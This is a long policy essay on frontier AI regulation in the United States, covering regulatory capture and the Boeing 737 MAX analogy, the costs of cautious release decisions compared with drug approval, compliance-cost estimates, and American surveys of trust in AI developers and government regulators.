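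The public usually loses this exchange because each person has too little at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies and costs 100 million customers $10 each. Customers lose $1 billion in total, twice what the companies gain. But each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, while few customers would give up an afternoon to oppose it and save $10.

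Lobbying is the most familiar way AI companies could gain this kind of influence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), published by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts that Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Pillsbury also mentions reports that officials edited the order in response to industry. Such changes may correct real mistakes, so they don't prove capture. Outsiders would need to see the drafts to judge whether the public lost anything.

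Staff movement between developers and regulators is harder to avoid. An official who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it, but the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for one. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. Excluding people like him would make CAISI more independent but reduce its expertise.

Regulators can also come to depend on companies for information. Commerce acted against Anthropic because of research by Amazon, which sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it is unclear what Amazon stood to gain. After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to models, computing power for its tests and staff to work alongside its evaluators. This help would improve the tests, but relying on it would make the government less able to run them if it fell out with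 Anthropic.

Finally, companies can support rules that only large firms can meet. A $10 million annual compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Stigler expected established firms to seek such barriers because keeping out new competitors can be worth more than a subsidy that new entrants would share.

### The evidence from AI policy

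Kevin Wei and colleagues studied these routes in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes would count as capture in the United States and how companies tried to bring them about. Agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Officials' deference to companies because of their prestige came up in 7, as did influence over the media.

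The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals and neglected others. Stigler, by contrast, was mainly concerned with regulation that protects established firms. The study records what 17 people believed before most current laws existed, and it cannot measure how often companies succeeded. But its emphasis on agenda-setting is useful, because a company that persuades legislators to ignore a problem may never need to lobby against a bill.

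By 2026, critics were also accusing leading developers of asking for too much regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Altman suggested an American-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries and could limit their access to models and markets. Start-ups and developers of open models would find certification much harder than companies that already have large legal and security teams.

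Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American developers were calling for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese open models were taking business from them. Mozilla estimated in a September report that open models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Von Thun and Loke both accepted that the companies' safety concerns were partly sincere.

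The developers reply that the rules they propose would apply to only a few powerful models, including their own. Most of their proposals support this, because they would require nothing of a start-up with little money.

But the thresholds only partly answer the charge. A challenger would face the full burden as soon as it built a competitive model, and a developer that publishes its model's weights might be unable to meet a rule that assumes it can monitor every user. Restrictions on Chinese rivals deserve even more suspicion, because they impose nothing on the American companies that ask for them. A rule's effect is more informative than the motives of the company that proposed it, so legislators should ask whether the rule would still make sense if that company's competitors had proposed it.

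### When politicians control the regulator

A regulator can be independent of the industry and still take orders from politicians. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the director of NIST took over temporarily.

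In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move from CAISI to the White House. The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that the centre still had no permanent leader and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry.

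Supporters of the move hope it will give CAISI more influence and money. They have a point, since the centre's independence achieved little in June, when it had no influence over the decision. But the arrangement also makes capture easier, because a company that wants a favourable result needs to persuade only a few people close to the president, who can overrule the experts without explaining why.

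### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Axios describes Amodei's proposal as an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft before airlines can fly them. The FAA has long allowed selected employees of aircraft makers to do some of the checking on its behalf, while the makers continue to pay them.

Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if just one sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

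Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know this. In 2019, an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work independently. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. It also found that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

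Delegation is not always this dangerous. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while the FAA relied heavily on delegation. The FAA could not realistically employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, but it needed to understand the riskiest parts well enough to notice when Boeing's account of them was incomplete.

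The same danger exists in AI, where nearly every proposal delegates some of the work. The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would not work for the developer. But if government staff only read the assessors' reports, they could gradually lose the ability to recognize a bad one.

### Whether capture is a reason for self-regulation

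Opponents of regulation often cite the risk that companies will control the regulator, but this is a weak argument for having no regulator. The worst result of capture is that companies set their own rules, and self-regulation lets them do that from the start. The 737 MAX is an especially poor example for the opponents' case, because the checks that failed were largely done by Boeing's own employees, even though Boeing had strong reason to avoid crashes that cost it about $20 billion.

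A captured regulator can still be worse than none. Its approval may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful, and its rules may keep out competitors. How much this matters depends on how likely capture is. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does 100 units of harm under self-regulation. An independent regulator would reduce this to 40 and cost 10 to run, for a total of 50. A captured regulator would also cost 10, leave the harm at 100 and add another 15 through false confidence and weaker competition, for a total of 125. If c is the probability of capture, the expected total is:

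50 × (1 − c) + 125 × c = 50 + 75c

This is less than 100 when c is below two-thirds, so on these figures a regulator with a 50% chance of being captured would still be worth having. If an independent regulator could reduce the harm only to 80, however, the total would be 90 without capture and 125 with it, and the limit on c would fall to 29%. The argument from capture is therefore strongest where regulators would achieve little even if they stayed independent.

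Capture is also usually partial, and a public agency leaves more evidence of it than a company does. Lawyers could examine the Commerce Department's order because a journalist obtained the letter. Someone who disagrees with a developer's decision to release a model has no comparable way to find out how its managers made that decision.

### Protecting a regulator's independence

More money would reduce CAISI's dependence on companies, but Congress has been slow to provide it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would raise its funding to $20 million, less than IFP's estimate for a minimal centre. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody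 yet knew exactly how much CAISI would need. A permanent legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself stop a president from replacing its director.

Congress could also move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. CAISI's duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits badly with judging that technology's dangers. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. It split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's main duties. The change at the FAA did not prevent the 737 MAX disaster, so a clearer mission is not enough.

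The usual remedy for staff is a waiting period before an official can join a company they have regulated. A long wait would discourage the experts the agency most needs from joining it, especially since companies pay much more. A shorter wait, combined with a rule that officials cannot handle cases involving a recent employer, would lose fewer recruits but give less protection.

A less expensive safeguard could be to require the regulator to publish its assessments, its reasons for any restriction and a record of its meetings with companies, except for details that would help an attacker. Officials could abuse that exception, so a court or a legislative committee would need to see the full version. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and publish within a few days.

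A second regulator can also expose the failures of the first. After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. AISI could similarly publish its own findings on an AI model that American officials had approved. But AISI tests unreleased models only with their developers' permission, and a company that disliked its reports could stop providing access.

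## What caution costs and who should weigh it

Even a competent and independent regulator could do harm by being too careful. Suppose a new AI model would help doctors find cancers earlier. If officials held it back for a year, some patients would die who could have lived. Opponents of regulation complain that safety advocates ignore these deaths and count only the ones a dangerous model might cause.

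### The two errors

Anyone who decides when to release a model can err by releasing a harmful system or by delaying a beneficial one. Drug regulators can make the same two kinds of error, which they name using terms from statistics. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) defines a Type I error as approving a drug that is unsafe or does not work, and a Type II error as failing to approve one that is safe or effective. A stricter standard usually makes Type I errors rarer and Type II errors more common, but better tests can reduce both.

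The public sees the harm from approving a dangerous product much more easily than the harm from delaying a useful one. Victims of a dangerous product can often identify it and the official who approved it, but patients who die waiting for a treatment rarely know that it could have saved them. Officials therefore have reason to fear a bad approval more than a needless delay. Developers have the opposite bias, because a delay immediately loses them sales, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

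### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against a possible danger before anyone has proved it is real. Its many versions differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a weak version, tells governments not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. The Wingspread Declaration, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

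In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form as common sense. He attacks a strong form that requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic.

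The strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid both releasing and withholding an AI model that finds software flaws, since the model can help both attackers and defenders. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and to fear new dangers more than familiar ones.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle requires companies to investigate their products before anyone gets hurt and to show that they are safe enough, but does not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. A presumption that a developer can overcome with evidence does give guidance, but how much depends on what the developer has to prove. If it must prove no appreciable risk, few powerful models could pass. If it must prove that the benefits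 exceed the risks, the principle becomes a cost-benefit test in which the developer has to wait until it has made its case.

Another reply is to apply precaution only to irreversible catastrophes, which is close to the Rio wording. A developer can release a delayed model next month, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies, or undo an epidemic. When only one of two possible mistakes can be corrected, waiting to learn more is valuable in itself. This version avoids Sunstein's criticism as long as waiting does not also risk a catastrophe. Those who fear losing a race with China say that waiting does carry that risk.

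### A worked decision

An invented example shows why sensible people can disagree about the same model. Suppose releasing it a month early is worth 50 to society, but the model might cause harm of 5,000 that another month of safety work would prevent. Society should delay if the expected harm is greater than the benefit, which is true when the chance of harm is above 1% (50 / 5,000).

The developer gains only 20 of the 50 in benefits and would bear only 200 of the harm. The regulator counts all the harm but only one-tenth of the benefits, because nobody blames it for missed benefits.

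| Who decides | Benefit counted | Harm counted | Delays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Developer | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Regulator | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |

If the chance of harm is 3%, the expected harm is 150 and society should wait, but the developer compares an expected loss of 6 with a gain of 20 and releases the model. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is 25 and society should go ahead, but the regulator weighs that harm against a benefit of only 5 and delays. Both are honest and agree on the probabilities, but the developer counts only part of the harm and the regulator counts only part of the benefit.

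A single mistake by the developer can do much more damage than one by the regulator. If a model's chance of harm is just below the developer's 10% limit, the developer releases it for a benefit of 50 despite an expected harm of almost 500, which leaves society about 450 worse off. The regulator's worst mistake is to delay a model just above its 0.1% limit, which leaves society about 45 worse off. But the regulator may make mistakes more often. Suppose there are 20 models with a 0.2% chance of harm and one with a 5% chance. Society loses 40 for each of the safer models the regulator delays, or 800 in total, and loses 200 when the developer releases the dangerous one. If there were only three safer models, society would lose only 120 from the regulator's delays, less than from the developer's mistake.

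The example also assumes that the extra month is useful. If the safety work removed only a tenth of the danger, society should delay only when the chance of harm was above 10%. A month spent waiting for an overworked agency to start its review would not reduce the danger at all.

### Delays in approving drugs

Economists have tried for decades to measure what caution costs in medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and estimated the net cost to patients as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines. The estimate mainly compares the benefits patients lost because there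 were fewer new drugs with the money they saved by not buying useless ones, so it is a poor guide to the value of preventing another thalidomide.

A later reform made the FDA faster: from 1992, drug companies paid it fees and it accepted deadlines for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000 years.

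One drug may be enough to reverse this result. The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis treatment, in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died, each losing 16 years of life, even the lower figure means more than 600,000 years lost, about twice the highest estimate of the years saved by faster approval. Another FDA official dismissed such deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. Still, an approval system can do well on most decisions and lose all the gains through one bad mistake. This matters even more for AI if the worst outcomes are catastrophic.

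The FDA's standard may be too strict for some drugs and too lax for others. Conventional trials allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the level that would minimize the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, a single risk limit for every AI model would be a mistake, because a model that offered a large medical advance would justify more risk than one that wrote slightly better advertisements.

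The FDA gives some drugs a faster priority review. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, these drugs were twice as likely to need label changes after approval. But their median benefit was 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, compared with 0.007 for drugs given standard review.

The 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed only partly support the idea that regulators are always too cautious. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA is careful because approving a harmful drug would damage its reputation, but he also found that press coverage and wealthy patient groups make it act faster. When the FDA disagreed with its outside advisers between 2008 and 2015, it was usually the more cautious side. But a study that continued to 2021 found that it approved more drugs than its advisers recommended, especially after they had voted against one.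 A regulator's bias evidently depends on who pressures it. More than half of the 15 studies come from two research programmes, and most measure the speed of the FDA's decisions rather than their quality.

Carpenter also found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market, and that every 100 extra staff shortened approvals by 3.3 months. For an AI regulator, hiring more evaluators may therefore be a safer way to reduce delay than setting tighter deadlines.

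Longer reviews will not find every danger. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs later required some safety action, such as a new warning, typically about two years after approval. Only two left the market for safety reasons. An extra month of review would probably have made little difference for most of the 36 drugs, so monitoring after release is also necessary.

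Drug delays are an imperfect comparison for AI delays. A patient with an untreatable disease may have no substitute for a delayed drug, while someone waiting 30 days for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one. A short delay is therefore less harmful for AI, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so delaying it postpones many benefits at once. The harms also differ, because a drug mainly endangers the people who take it, and its manufacturer can stop making it.

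### Rules that delay and rules that disclose

The objection that regulation delays releases mostly does not apply to the American state laws now in force. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that under SB 53 a developer must publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments before releasing it. No official has to approve the report, so the developer can release the model the same day. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

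SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 did not require this, and an analysis for the California Assembly called the draft's shutdown provision "a disclosure requirement only".

| Type of rule | Example | Effect on the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only the time it takes to prepare the documents |
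| Testing and advice | OpenAI's plan for CAISI | A wait until the tests end or the deadline passes |
| Emergency suspension | FRONTIER Act | 45 days at first, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Approval | Second stage of Hassabis's plan | A wait until the model passes |

A rule that costs little is worth having at a much lower level of risk. In the worked example, a disclosure rule that costs society 1 and removes a tenth of the danger would be worth adopting if the chance of harm is above 0.2%, compared with 1% for the month's delay. Sunstein suggests a similar scale, in which weak evidence of harm justifies more research, stronger evidence justifies disclosure, and still stronger evidence justifies controls. But disclosure reduces danger only if somebody acts on it, and a developer could publish an estimated 3% chance of harm and release the model anyway.

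### What compliance costs

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects official estimates for several AI rules. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. The rule closest to a frontier safety law was proposed by the Commerce Department under President Biden and would have required quarterly reports on the most advanced models. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this estimate far too low.

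As a check, Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. Chatbots are weak evidence, but even the highest estimate implies a small cost. At $395 an hour, the highest rate he mentions, 1,140 hours would cost about $450,000. That is roughly 0.14% of yearly AI spending for a company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years. Outside audits and safety tests would add to the cost.

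Rinehart's larger figures concern California's privacy rules, which apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. State economists expected the risk assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year. Those amounts total less than $800 million over ten years, so Rinehart's ten-year figure of $4–7 billion, which he bases on the state's numbers, appears to be several times too high. None of these estimates covers SB 53, the RAISE Act or Europe's rules for general-purpose models.

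Business groups cite much larger losses. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, repeats a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of a state law on algorithmic discrimination. But the effects of that law would be a poor guide to the cost of safety rules for a few frontier developers.

### The $600 billion estimate

The trade association CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion. One of the estimate's two parts is $39 billion from cheaper government contracts. The paper assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that a single national rulebook would increase AI use by 20% among professional-services contractors. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

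The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will raise American economic output by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA credits that whole increase to preemption, which amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws. If state laws prevented only a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

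CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has also published a figure of up to $269 billion for the same policy, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA reasonably argues that conflicting state rules could slow the use of AI, but its calculation does not measure by how much, or estimate the separate cost of delaying a frontier model.

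### Competition with China

One argument against caution is that if American developers wait, Chinese developers will overtake them, leaving the world less safe and the United States less influential. CCIA uses this argument to support preemption, and Zuckerberg applies it to delays of as little as a month.

The effect of a delay on the American lead depends on whether it stops releases or training. Suppose Chinese models are four months behind, which was Mozilla's estimate in September for open models generally, and an American review adds a month to every release. The gap between the models that people can use falls to three months. Later reviews do not shrink it further, provided that developers keep training the next model during each review. A pause in training is more serious, since each month of it could shorten the lead by a month. Disclosure rules should have almost no effect on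 the lead.

A quick release can also help the followers, who can train their own models on the new model's answers. Holding back a release might therefore slow Chinese developers too, though it is hard to know by how much. American companies delayed releases and paused some training in the summer of 2026 without obviously losing their lead, but these interruptions lasted only weeks.

If falling behind could lead to disaster, that risk belongs in the calculation. In the worked example, suppose a month's delay raises the chance of an equally bad outcome, again 5,000, by one percentage point. This adds 50 to the harm from delay, so society should wait only if the chance that the model causes harm is above 2%, instead of 1%. To justify the developer's limit of 10%, a month's delay would have to raise the chance of the other disaster by nine percentage points. People who cite this risk to oppose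 short reviews need to explain why one month would raise it so much.

An agreement with China could make caution less of a disadvantage, because neither country would lose ground if both slowed down. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has suggested a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, which would be harder than it was under SALT because software is easier to hide than missiles.

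### Who should weigh the costs

Deciding how much a month of benefits should count is a value judgement, like deciding what risk is acceptable. Legislators could make that judgement and require the regulator to publish both the losses it expects from a delay and the harms it expects the delay to prevent. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution already call for examining the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

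Requiring a regulator to weigh benefits against risks would keep it from ignoring the benefits, but would not produce reliable probabilities. If credible estimates of a catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 10%, a developer and a regulator could each pick a number that supported what it already wanted. The decision would then depend on who had the burden of proof. A law could require the developer to justify releasing a model during a short review, perhaps 30 days, and require the regulator to justify any longer delay. The developer would then have a reason to share its evidence early, and the regulator could not block a model indefinitely by failing to decide.

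## Whom people trust to keep AI safe

When a developer and a regulator disagree about a risk, most people cannot check either side's figures, so they have to decide whom to believe. Politicians take notice of what they decide. Surveys can measure whom people trust but cannot show whether that trust is justified.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or organization, while trustworthiness is a quality they have or lack, whatever anyone else thinks. Bernie Madoff's investors, for example, trusted him while he was defrauding them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable at the relevant task.

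O'Neill therefore thinks that simply aiming for more trust is a mistake, because people need to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. Suppose two medical chatbots, one reliable and one unreliable, each have 1,000 potential users. An advertising campaign for AI in medicine raises the share who trust each chatbot from 40% to 60%, so another 200 people get good advice and another 200 get bad advice. If the bad advice harms people more than the good advice helps them, the campaign has left people worse off overall, even though a survey would show that trust had risen.

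Low trust in developers may be a sensible response to the evidence, since several have weakened their safety promises. It would be encouraging if trust rose and fell with companies' conduct, but a single percentage can't show whether it does.

### Confidence in companies and in government

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 67% had "not too much or no confidence" in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". A smaller majority, 59%, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026).

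Other surveys seem to have different results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll on who should oversee AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compares trust in several kinds of organization. Gallup (2026) measured general confidence in American institutions.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
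| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in government to regulate it effectively | 59% had little or none | 67% had little or none |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 US registered voters | Who should oversee AI | 28% chose the tech industry | 26% chose the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | US adults | Trust to use AI responsibly | AI companies had net trust of −14 | The federal government scored lower |
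| Gallup, June 2026 | US adults | General confidence in institutions | 20% had high confidence in large technology companies | 27% had high confidence in the presidency and 9% in Congress |

In the Fox poll, 61% of voters chose the states, Congress or the president, more than twice the share that chose the industry. The industry narrowly led as a single answer because the poll split government into three options. Women and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself, but they also favoured slow, careful development more than others did, so they evidently didn't choose the industry in order to speed up development.

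Morning Consult asked about using AI, which is different from regulating it. Someone might fear that the government will use AI for surveillance and still want the government to inspect OpenAI. Another problem is that "the government" can mean several things, as Gallup's figures show. More people had high confidence in the presidency than in large technology companies, but more people also had very little or no confidence in it (55% compared with 41%). Congress, which would have to pass any safety law, did worst of the three.

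Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is also falling, according to Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% do not trust businesses at all on this. "Businesses" could include a bank that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built it, so these findings are only indirect evidence about trust in frontier developers.

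There is less evidence about trust in independent bodies. In 2025, Gallup and the think tank SCSP found that majorities of Americans favoured government regulation, shared rules among companies and testing by independent experts. Many respondents apparently saw these as compatible. But people who support independent testing in principle may not trust a particular tester, and most voters have probably never heard of METR or CAISI.

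### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but many doubt it can do so properly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 59% wanted AI "strictly regulated because of its potential risks", while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in a poll published in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in a January Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly (*Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026).

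These answers are consistent, because people can think a job belongs to the government and still expect the government to do it badly. One person might doubt the government because they expect officials to be too strict, and another because they expect officials to do nothing. A Utah teacher had the second concern when she complained to the Associated Press that the president would let companies "do whatever they want". Questions about confidence alone do not separate these views, so opponents and supporters of regulation can both cite the 67%.

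The answers also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The shift had begun by March 2025, when 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats told Pew they had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Trump had been in office for only two months by then, though some Democrats may already have been judging his administration's AI policies. Much of this trust seems to be trust in the president, and the parties could switch positions again after the next election.

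Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but they trust its developers only slightly more. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on the country. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Ignorance of the technology therefore can't be the only reason the public distrusts developers.

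All these surveys come from the United States, where the parties disagree sharply about the government's role. They are a poor guide to how much Europeans trust the Commission or how much Britons trust AISI.

### What the exit polls measured

In the November 2026 exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This result is even harder to interpret because the question combined two subjects. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes its result as about "AI data centers", which makes the buildings sound like the main concern.

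In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The researchers asked people to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of responses, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

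CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. The exit polls are good evidence that AI and its infrastructure mattered to voters, but they do not show whether those voters wanted licensing, audits or liability, or whom they would trust to run any of them.

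### A model of users, developers and regulators

Surveys also cannot show whether trust makes AI safer. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied that question with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best choice. Each round of their game has one user, one developer and one regulator:

- The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does without it.
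- The developer either follows the safety rules, which costs extra, or ignores them.
- The regulator either pays to monitor developers and punish violations, or saves the money.

In one set of their figures, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for breaking the rules is 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding when the user adopts the system. Monitoring costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs are:

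| | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer, regulator monitors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe developer, regulator does not monitor | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe developer, regulator monitors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe developer, regulator does not monitor | 4 | 4 |

Regulators earn more by not monitoring, whatever developers do. Once regulators stop monitoring, developers earn 4 by ignoring the rules and 3.5 by following them, so they ignore them. A larger penalty would make no difference because nobody would impose it. Users then adopt the unsafe system only if it is still better than nothing.

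One solution is to pay regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. With these figures, a bonus above 1 makes it worthwhile to monitor an unsafe developer. But if the bonus works and developers become safe, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop monitoring. Unsafe development then returns, and the cycle starts again. In the simulations, bonuses produced lasting trust only if users were better off with an unsafe system than with none.

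The other solution relies on discerning users, who know the regulator's record and adopt a system only if that record is good. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding from these users. If every developer is safe, monitoring pays when:

Share of discerning users > cost of monitoring / funding from adoption

If monitoring costs 0.5 and funding is 4, the share has to exceed 12.5%. If monitoring costs 5, as in another set of Alalawi and colleagues' figures, the share would have to exceed 125%, which is impossible.

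Safety lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 and the penalty lowers it by 1.5, so following the rules is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting both a discerning user and a regulator that monitors is above one-third. Users benefit from adopting only if enough developers are safe, because punishing a developer does not undo the harm. If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, more than half of developers must be safe.

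When monitoring was cheap, the simulations settled on safe development, active regulators and widespread trust. When it was expensive, discerning users could make things worse, because regulators still did not monitor properly and these users refused even systems that would have benefited them. This is a good argument for governments to pay for better testing, since asking the public to be more discerning achieves little when testing is too expensive.

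### What the model leaves out

The result depends on users knowing which regulators do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original work did not explain how users would know this, and adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate. CAISI's users would have this problem now, because the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments. The Pew results are also discouraging, because people who judge a regulator by the president's party are not judging it by whether it does its job, as the model requires.

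In the version with discerning users, everyone else refuses AI, but in reality some people trust any system that seems to work. When regulators do their job well, these people get the same benefits as discerning users without the effort of checking. Others might then copy them until too few discerning users remained to hold regulators accountable. *Trust or Check?* (2026) examines a related problem by defining trust as checking less often over repeated encounters. It argues that checking has to take little effort, or companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

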